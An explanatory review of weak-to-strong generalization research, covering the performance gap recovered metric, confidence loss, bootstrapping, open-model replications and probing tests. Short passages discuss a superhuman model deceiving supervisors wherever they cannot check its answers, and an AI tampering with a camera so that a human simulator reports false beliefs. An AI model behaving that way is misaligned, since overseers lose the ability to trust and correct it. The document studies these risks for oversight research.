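# Weak-to-Strong Generalization as Elicitation: Safety Result or Capability Method?

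## The experiment, its measure and the two ways to read it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model is trained on a less capable model's answers and ends up performing the task better than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They studied it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected to meet later, when people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But the effect also matters to anyone who wants good performance from a strong model and has only mediocre training data, so it is fair to ask whether the result belongs to AI safety or to ordinary work on improving model performance.

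### How models learn from labels, and where the labels run out

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, science and computer code, but it does not readily follow instructions. Developers then finetune it, which means training it for a much shorter time on examples they choose for a purpose. Each example typically has a label, which is the answer the developers want. For a proposed answer to a science question, the label might be "correct" or "incorrect". Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. Developers hope the model will then generalize, meaning that it will also be right about examples it was not trained on.

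A request to a conversational assistant seldom has one correct answer, so developers collect comparisons. People look at several responses to the same request and mark which they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences. The assistant then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works well as long as the people making the comparisons can tell a good response from a bad one.

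Burns and colleagues asked what happens when people cannot reliably judge a model's work. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. People could still supply labels, but many would be wrong, and nobody would know which. In its summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI wrote that humans will be "weak supervisors" relative to such a model.

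In 2023 there was no broadly superhuman model on which to test this, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. Unlike people supervising a superhuman system, the experimenters have the correct answers and can check what the larger model has learned.

### Three training runs and one ratio

A weak-to-strong experiment needs a task, a set of correct labels (the ground truth) and two models of different ability. It consists of three runs:

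1. The experimenters finetune the small model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. They then have it predict labels for examples it did not train on, and some of those predictions are wrong.
2. They finetune the large model on the weak supervisor's predictions. This is the strong student, and it never sees the ground truth.
3. They finetune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for the best the large model can do.

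For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other half for the student. All three models then face the same test questions, scored against ground truth. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

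One of the paper's smaller experiments, which uses images instead of text, shows the arithmetic well. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that names the right category for 56.6% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The strong models came from a method called DINO. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO as "self-distillation with no labels". The network learns to turn pictures into useful lists of numbers, called features, without labels for what the pictures show.

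Burns and colleagues used two DINO networks, a smaller one (ResNet-50) and a stronger one (ViT-B/8). They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and picks the category with the highest total. They trained the classifiers on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000.

| Strong model | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
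|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 points over AlexNet out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. The ResNet-50 student has a higher PGR even though it is the less accurate classifier, because its ceiling is much closer to AlexNet's accuracy. A PGR is therefore best read together with the three accuracies used to calculate it.

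The ceiling also depends on how the experimenters build it. Caron and colleagues reported 80.1% on ImageNet for a linear classifier on DINO features, and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review of the field, attributes that figure to ViT-B/8, the network in the table's lower row. Burns and colleagues got 74.9% from the same kind of network with only 40,000 labelled images. With 80.1% as the ceiling, the student's PGR drops to about 32%, although the student has not changed. This recalculation is rough because the two test procedures differed. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", but it measures only what one training recipe got out of that model.

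### The premise of elicitation

Burns and colleagues expect that a student can beat its supervisor because a strong pretrained model has already learned most of what the task requires. They suggest, for example, that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then need only "elicit what the strong model already knows" rather than teach it anything new, and flawed labels may be enough to indicate which task is wanted. Training still rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and they note that with unlimited data a perfect fit to those labels would bring the PGR to zero.

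The DINO experiment is close to a pure case of this. The network was frozen, so AlexNet's labels could not teach it new features. They could only determine which combinations of existing features go with which category. DINO had also seen no classification labels in pretraining, so it could not have been repeating answers it had seen before. That is harder to rule out for language models, whose pretraining text probably contains questions much like the test questions. The image result shows that noisy labels can draw out distinctions a network formed without labels. But it is one experiment on one task, and people are good at sorting photographs into familiar categories.

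The vocabulary of elicitation comes from an older and harder problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera, so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. To predict the misleading video correctly, the model must in some sense have inferred that the camera was tampered with, and the problem is to train it to report this. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a "reporter" on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, would not ensure that it stays honest on hard ones, because two different reporters would pass such training. The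 direct translator puts what the model has inferred into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers on easy cases, but when the video fools the person, the human simulator reports the person's false belief.

Weak-to-strong training is less favourable than this in one respect, because its labels are full of mistakes by design. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the human labels are correct, and they observe that any mistake would tip training toward the human simulator, which copies it. If students nonetheless beat their supervisors, something must be working against imitation, at least at the scale of current experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because their strong models had little practice at predicting small models' outputs, while a future model trained on human writing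 may be very good at predicting what humans say.

### Steering what people cannot check, or saving on labels

OpenAI presented the result as a step toward controlling models that people cannot evaluate. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the aim is to elicit a strong model's capabilities as if one could train it on ground truth. People would train the model to answer truthfully on questions they can judge, though imperfectly, and rely on it to apply the concept of truth to questions they cannot judge at all. The paper's examples of what to elicit include whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people and whether code contains a back door. A model that answered such questions reliably could serve as a reward model or a safety filter for other systems. On this reading, a high PGR is early evidence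 that weak supervisors can steer strong models.

The steering reading is more natural for questions of fact than for questions of preference. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for the paper, *weak to strong generalization*, pointed out that if the labels express what people want, it sounds good for a student to imitate them faithfully, but not to replace them with some other "correct" preferences. The commenter granted an exception for actions whose consequences people cannot follow, but doubted that anyone would keep collecting preferences about such actions when they could tell the model what outcome they wanted. The objection is weaker when the question is whether code has a back door, because the supervisor wants the truth even where it contradicts the supervisor's own label.

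The other reading sets aside the supervision of superhuman systems and takes the experiment as a measure of how much of a model's full performance can be obtained with weak labels, which are cheaper than correct ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) treat this as a budgeting problem in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They assigned a fictitious price of one dollar to a correct label and ten cents to a weak one, had a small model produce the weak labels, and trained a larger model on various mixtures of the two. On average across five yes-or-no language tasks, buying only weak labels did best for budgets of up to $64, a mixture did best between $256 and $512, and buying only correct labels did best from $1,024 upward.

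This calculation does not depend on what the labels are about. Burns and colleagues saw the commercial side too, and counted it as an advantage of their set-up that success would make today's models more convenient to align. Later work has taken the language of elicitation further from its original use. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, classes a gain in reasoning from a weaker model's drafts as an instance of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues used that term for the problem of the diamond and the camera.

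Few researchers hold only one of the two readings. Mallen and Belrose treat their budgeting problem as part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models when reliable judgement is scarce, and their example is detecting security holes in AI-written software. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, ask whether weak human feedback can align a superhuman model without degrading its capabilities, a question about both safety and capability. A forum essay, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), introduces the method as an approach to "alignment (and capabilities)". Its author argues that the method matters most where accurate labels are missing, and that human values are clearly such a case.

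The readings differ in practice over whether a developer can buy correct labels. If good labels are only expensive, the developer can buy a few hundred and test the student on them to find out whether training on the weak labels worked. With a large enough budget, the developer can skip the weak labels altogether. The steering reading is about tasks for which the developer can't buy correct labels at any price.

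### What the ratio leaves out

PGR cannot show which reading is right, because it does not measure safety. It is calculated from three performance figures, in the same way for a classifier of dog breeds as for a detector of dangerous code, so safety enters only through the experimenters' choice of task. Even on a well-chosen task, PGR does not distinguish between kinds of error, so two students with the same PGR could miss completely different back doors. The top value, 1, means that the student performs as well as a model trained in the ordinary way on correct labels, but that model might not be safe to deploy.

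The experiment is meant to represent a case without ground truth, where nobody can train the ceiling model or score the student or the supervisor, so none of the three numbers in the formula is available. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that they checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, while holding out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. When Burns previewed the work in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an audience member asked how anyone would know, with human labels and no test accuracy, that a model was generalizing as its supervisors intended. Burns left most of the question to future work, but suggested measuring how many different generalizations fit the same labels. By his reasoning, if several fit and their predictions differ widely, we should not trust the one that training happened to produce.

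Leike calls reliance on the method in such cases a "leap of faith" and says that he is not a fan of taking it. He would rather use weak-to-strong training as one check among several, for instance by comparing a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels. He worries that a superhuman model could recognize the point at which its supervisors can no longer check its answers, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. To avoid this problem, the plan in the paper relies on the assumption that base models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals of their own. The experiment does not test that assumption. A model that answered correctly wherever the experimenters held the ground truth, and deceived them everywhere else, would still earn a PGR of 1.

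## What the first experiments recovered

Most of the experiments in the 2023 paper used base models from the GPT-4 family. These models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but the amount of compute used to pretrain them spans seven orders of magnitude. This let Burns and colleagues vary the capability gap between supervisor and student. In the widest pairing, a model about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, supervised GPT-4.

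### Naive finetuning on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues began with naive finetuning, which means training the student on the weak labels with no special technique. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with about as many yeses as noes, so that a model guessing at random would score 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of yes.

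In the chess experiments, a model received the moves leading up to a puzzle from lichess.org and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student.

The reward modelling experiments used the human comparisons on which OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models. The ground truth was human preference. Burns and colleagues did not go on to train an assistant with the resulting reward models.

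| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Same supervisor, larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median of 22) | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

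Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. For supervising superhuman models, though, the last column matters more than any single PGR, because models will improve while human supervisors stay roughly as capable as they are now. That column is encouraging for the language tasks but not for the chess puzzles. Some chess students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without finetuning.

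Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded from these results that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student may fall short of its ceiling because it has learned to predict the supervisor, errors included. To check for this, Burns and colleagues tracked each student's accuracy against ground truth during training. Accuracy typically rose throughout when supervisor and student were close in ability, but when they were far apart, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch, or pass through the data. Developers usually worry about overfitting when a model memorizes individual examples over many epochs. A weak-to-strong student can overfit during the first one,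 without memorizing anything, because the supervisor's mistakes follow patterns that carry over to new examples.

The researchers measured how far each student's accuracy had fallen from its peak by the end of training. Stopping at the peak added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Finding the peak requires ground truth, so this method can't be used where ground truth is missing. The obvious substitute is to stop when the student best predicts a held-out set of weak labels. On the language tasks, this left students about 10 points below the peak, so it captured only around a third of the benefit.

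Adding more weak labels can do similar damage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which one model was trained on another's outputs. Adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the models differed greatly in capacity. A developer therefore can't assume that buying more cheap, weak labels will help.

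Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, which is how often the student gives the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. With naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student copies some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student has repeated a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

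Larger students, however, repeated the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This is surprising because training rewards agreement with the supervisor, and a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. In their first tests with artificial errors, students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, the favourable trend depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

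### The confidence loss

If imitation is the problem, one remedy is to let the student disagree. During finetuning, a loss function scores how far the student's prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the student to reduce that score. Burns and colleagues added a second target, which is the student's own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is an example, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for mismatch between a prediction and a target. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction turned into a firm answer, which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

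For each batch of examples, training then goes as follows:

1. The student gives a probability for every example.
2. The procedure sets t so that exactly half of the examples lie above it, which fits datasets in which half of the correct answers are "yes".
3. It turns each of the student's probabilities into a 1 or a 0.
4. It mixes those firm answers with the weak labels and trains the student toward the mixture.

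The weight α on the student's own answers starts at 0, so training initially uses only the weak labels. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8, with the threshold t at 0.5 and the weight α at 0.75. Naive finetuning would pull the student down toward 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. If the student had assigned 0.4, which is below t, the target would be 0.075. The loss reinforces the student's current answer, so it helps only if the student tends to be right where the two disagree.

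On the language tasks, the confidence loss usually beat naive finetuning for large students but did slightly worse for smaller ones. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues place the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in performance. The size of the improvement is less certain than the end point, because they write in the introduction that naive finetuning of GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap.

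The confidence loss seems to help in the way the researchers hoped. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting. For large gaps, stopping training at the best moment instead of relying on the weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

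### Bootstrapping and generative finetuning

On chess, naive finetuning worked well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large, which suggests crossing a large gap in several steps. In bootstrapping, a small model M₁ labels data for a somewhat larger model M₂, which trains on those labels and then labels fresh data for M₃, and so on up to the largest model. Burns and colleagues put two models between the supervisor and the final student and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had levelled off before.

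Bootstrapping appeals to alignment researchers because it matches an old plan in which people align a slightly superhuman model and use it to align a smarter one. Outside chess, preliminary experiments gave small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. This is what one would expect from the naive results, since PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so there was no decline for smaller steps to prevent.

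Reward modelling improved with generative finetuning instead. Before training on the weak labels, the student learns to predict the text of the conversations and candidate responses, as in pretraining. This step ignores which response people preferred and includes the responses they ranked worst, so in principle it gives the student no information about the correct labels. It is meant to make whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones more prominent in the student's internal representations.

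Generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. It also improves models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training to keep the comparison fair. When they also used ground truth to choose the best point to stop training, PGR reached about 30 to 40%. They note that some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned something from the text that a weak supervisor could not have provided.

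Many other ideas failed in preliminary trials. Neither losses designed for noisy labels nor standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as dropout and weight decay, brought significant improvement. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70 to 80%. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so some may work better than they appeared to.

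Each successful method helped mainly on one kind of task, and Burns and colleagues say the confidence loss "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". They could match methods to tasks only because they had ground truth.

### Replications on open models

OpenAI's reward modelling data and GPT-4 models are not public, so other groups have repeated the experiments with public models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. It tested them on the original language tasks and a few others, 25 datasets in all. On four datasets every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21. EleutherAI scored the models by ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly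 chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models, or on the supervisor and student belonging to the same family.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were small enough that chance could plausibly explain them (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the rise to nearly 80% in the 2023 paper, which involved a much larger gap between models than the one EleutherAI tested. By EleutherAI's rough estimate, its pair of models falls in a range where Burns and colleagues had also found little effect from the confidence loss.

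EleutherAI tried several other ways to make the student rely more on what it had learned in pretraining. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, though a gain had seemed possible because even a copy that imitated the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers (probes) to the strong model's internal activations and used them to answer the questions directly, to discard suspicious labels or to replace the labels. All three uses did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets.

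EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already draw out nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. The results fit that view but do not establish it. Where a student still falls short of the ceiling set by training on correct labels, that training either added new knowledge or drew out existing knowledge that none of the weak-label methods reached.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the weak-to-strong procedure with larger and more recent open models and finds bigger gains on tasks where the supervisor and student are less similar. This is plausible if dissimilar models make different mistakes. But similarity depended mostly on the task, so some other feature of those tasks might explain the bigger gains.

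Other changes to the loss have also helped. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes the student for departing from the weak label even when that label is close to 50%, so it pulls a confident student back toward 50%. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the label and the student's prediction in the formula. If the weak label is exactly 50%, the reversed penalty is the same whatever the student predicts, so it doesn't pull the student toward the label. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compares the two losses on the GPT-2 series, using a dataset of preferences about harmlessness. Reverse cross-entropy consistently produced better students, while the confidence loss helped only slightly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also reports that reverse cross-entropy is robust to how confident the teacher is.

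Another approach improves the labels by combining several weak supervisors into an ensemble. On language and reward modelling data, the same paper finds that students of an ensemble have lower test loss than students of a single teacher. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tests ensembles on pairs of models from the open Pythia series, including a setting in which the test questions are harder than the supervisors' training questions. The students consistently improved on the baseline, except where the models were too small to learn much, and in some yes-or-no experiments they reached their ceiling. Part of such a gain may come from better supervision, since several models can cancel out one another's errors. This is useful in practice, but it differs from a student going further beyond the same labels.

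### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In all the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. People supervising a superhuman model would often have to judge unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one scanner and has to read images from another.

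To imitate this, they trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label versions altered by one of 19 kinds of artificial corruption. They trained the student on those labels and tested it on images with the same kind of corruption. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, PGR was negative, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. The basic effect, which had appeared on every informative dataset in EleutherAI's replication, failed in most cases when the supervisor labeled images unlike those it had been trained on.

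Jeon and colleagues then compared several methods, including their own, RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted average of labels from several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts the weights along with the student, so that some supervisors come to count for more than others. The table gives PGR in percent for some of their tests. In the "shifted" rows, the supervisor's training data came from different places, hospitals, periods or reviewers than the student's.

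| Test | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Equal-weight ensemble | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, not shifted | 61 | 68 | 55 | 62 | 66 |
| Three image datasets, shifted (average) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Amazon reviews, not shifted | 53 | 27 | 36 | 46 | 72 |
| Amazon reviews, shifted | 30 | 18 | 33 | 29 | 86 |

The image experiments again use AlexNet and the stronger DINO network, and the review experiments use Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The naive figure for ImageNet is calculated from the accuracies Jeon and colleagues report. Neither 2023 method worked reliably in these experiments. The confidence loss helped on ordinary photographs, made almost no difference on the shifted image datasets, and did worse than naive finetuning on the reviews. Bootstrapping helped somewhat on shifted images but hurt on ordinary ones.

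The PGR figures for reviews make small differences in accuracy look large, because the supervisor and the ceiling model scored almost the same. Without a shift, the supervisor was right on 67.7% of reviews and the ceiling model on 69.4%, so the confidence loss's deficit of 25 points of PGR amounts to less than half a point of accuracy. The shifted reviews also came with more training examples, which may have raised the figures in that row. The image results are easier to trust because the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are wide, and even RAVEN closes less than half of the gap. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the supervisor scored 43.8%, a RAVEN student with three supervisors 52.8% and the ceiling model 94.8%.

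RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even without access to correct labels. But the supervisors in the main tests differed only in the random seed used to train them, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture how human experts differ. Experts who share a misconception would agree on the same wrong labels, and RAVEN's first stage would train the student on them.

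A shift can also change how well a misleading cue works. In the Waterbirds dataset, a model can often recognize a water bird by the water behind it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes following the usual weak-to-strong finetuning with a second round of training on examples selected by confidence. It finds that this selection helps significantly in some settings.

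Reinforcing the student's own answers can also do harm. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) applies the confidence loss to tasks meant to measure trustworthiness, and students tended to get worse as α increased. The trade-off is clearer in an experiment by Somerstep and colleagues, who wanted GPT-4o mini to learn a style from a weak teacher without losing accuracy. They could not change the loss on OpenAI's commercial models, so they approximated the method by giving each training question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the strong model itself. The student became more accurate but picked up less of the style. Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly protected accuracy. When the weak supervisor is meant to teach something the student does not already do, such as a preferred style, encouraging the student to stick to its own answers works against the training.

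*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows most clearly how well the earlier methods work on preference data. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four of these methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the student's knowledge without any labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. The best PGR was 0.23, on a test that included data from sources not used in training.

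Most baselines also scored around 0.2 on two other tasks, checking math solutions and checking computer code. Wen and colleagues had designed all three tests to be hard and made sure that a model could not solve them just by remembering its pretraining data, so it is unsurprising that scores were lower than on the 2023 language tasks. AI agents that searched for new methods on the chat data later did far better. But the 0.23 reached after a week of expert tuning is close to the 10 to 20% that naive finetuning had recovered on ChatGPT's preference data in 2023.

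## Tests of whether the strong model already had the ability

When a student beats its supervisor, Burns and colleagues expect the extra accuracy to come from abilities the student gained in pretraining, which the weak labels only elicit. A high performance gap recovered (PGR) is consistent with this, but does not rule out that the student learned something new while training on those labels.

Testing whether a model already had an ability requires a definition of having an ability without showing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could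 ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. The definition leaves out abilities that only finetuning reveals. These are the hard cases for weak-to-strong experiments, because finetuning can both elicit existing abilities and teach new ones.

### Asking the model before finetuning it

The easiest test is to prompt the strong model directly. Burns and colleagues did this on seven of their language tasks, with a short instruction for each. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the instruction was to respond with 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The zero-shot prompt contained only the instruction and the question, and the five-shot prompt added five correctly labeled examples.

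Most model sizes did poorly with five-shot prompting, but accuracy rose steeply with size. For the largest models, it was comparable to finetuning on ground truth on many of the tasks. Five examples can hardly teach a model science or ethics, so these models must have had most of the ability already. This is good evidence for elicitation, but it also makes the weak-to-strong result on these tasks less impressive, because five examples were enough to elicit the ability.

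The researchers then had the weak supervisor label the five examples in the prompt. Its errors lowered accuracy compared with correct labels, but for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels still did at least as well as naive finetuning on the weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

On chess puzzles, some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the base model did without any finetuning. The base model could attempt the puzzles because they use the same notation as the chess games in the GPT-4 family's pretraining data. Those games were by players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale of playing strength. A student that does worse than the base model may still have a positive PGR, because the formula compares it only with its supervisor and not with the model it started from. In these cases the weak labels hid an ability instead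 of eliciting it, and a developer would have done better to discard them. Any claim of elicitation should therefore report how the strong model performs before finetuning.

### Correct labels for easy examples only

Weak supervisors tend to be right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones. To study difficulty separately from label errors, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels for easy examples only and tested them on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

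The chess puzzles have Elo ratings based on how well people did on them. The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. Averaged over all test puzzles, these models beat the base model. The improvement extended past the cutoff, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more, the finetuned models did about as well as the base model or slightly worse.

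If elicitation only requires showing the model which task is wanted, finetuning on easy puzzles should have been enough. The pretraining games record the moves people played, while solving a puzzle requires finding the best move, and tens of thousands of easy puzzles make that difference clear. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had a hidden ability to solve hard puzzles that the easy ones failed to bring out, or whether the base model was already playing at its limit. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of difficulty for the model, because they describe how hard the whole puzzle is for people, and the model had to give only the first move.

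The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so the researchers rated each example by the smallest model that consistently got it right. They then included harder examples in the training set while keeping its size fixed. Accuracy generally rose as the examples got harder, so training on easy examples limited accuracy even when every label was correct. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, and models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well. But GPT-4's rankings were noisy, so some of the "easy" questions may not have been easy.

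### What a linear probe can read

Another approach is to look inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier like those on top of the frozen DINO networks. It can't work out much for itself, so if it answers correctly, the information was probably present in the model's internal activations in a simple form. Burns and colleagues applied probes to the model's final activations and compared three procedures on a subset of the language tasks:

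| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the base model with correct labels | 72% |
| Finetune the model on weak labels, then train a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Finetune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

The probe on the base model is ten points less accurate than full finetuning. Some of this gap may come from knowledge that the base model already has, but in earlier layers or in a form too complicated for the probe to detect. Some may also come from knowledge that the model learned only from the correct labels.

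Finetuning on weak labels before probing closes 60% of that gap. Although the weak labels are often wrong, training on them made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart inside the model. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. So the student's activations contain correct information that its answers do not reflect, and some of its mistakes come from copying the supervisor rather than from lacking the information. Burns and colleagues compare this to Kirichenko and colleagues' (2023) finding that models trained on biased data can give very biased answers while representing the right concept surprisingly well.

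The results are consistent with finetuning only making latent knowledge more accessible, but the weak labels are right more often than not, so they could also have helped the network form new distinctions. The probe also needs ground-truth labels to reach 78%. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training might make latent knowledge more prominent, but it assumes that the strong model learned the relevant features in pretraining, so it isn't evidence that real models did.

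In a stricter version of the weak-to-strong experiment, Burns and colleagues froze both the supervisor and the student and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. Full finetuning gave better results, but the trends were similar. A frozen student can't learn new features, and neither could the DINO students in the image experiment. At least part of the weak-to-strong gain on language tasks therefore comes from features the strong model already had.

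### Changing the supervisor's mistakes

Weak labels may not bring out an ability that the strong model already has. Burns and colleagues tested this by training the same strong model on labels with different errors.

They first tested a student that could copy its supervisor perfectly. The supervisor was a linear classifier trained on some of a medium-sized model's activations on SciQ questions. The student was a linear classifier that could use more of the activations, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. It barely improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's answers far more often than those answers were right.

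They then made new labels with the same error rate by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these were much more accurate than the labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so with enough examples they cancel out and only the truth predicts the labels. In a third variant, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor limited to 300 features. The student recovered only to about that supervisor's accuracy, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

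Tests on the ordinary language tasks confirmed that labels of equal accuracy can have very different effects. The researchers placed the errors on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the ceiling model was most or least confident, or at random, and PGR varied enormously. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students quickly learned the pattern of errors, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. Random errors are the most favorable case, but people who can't follow a superhuman model's work are unlikely to make them. They are more likely to be wrong about the same kinds of things each time.

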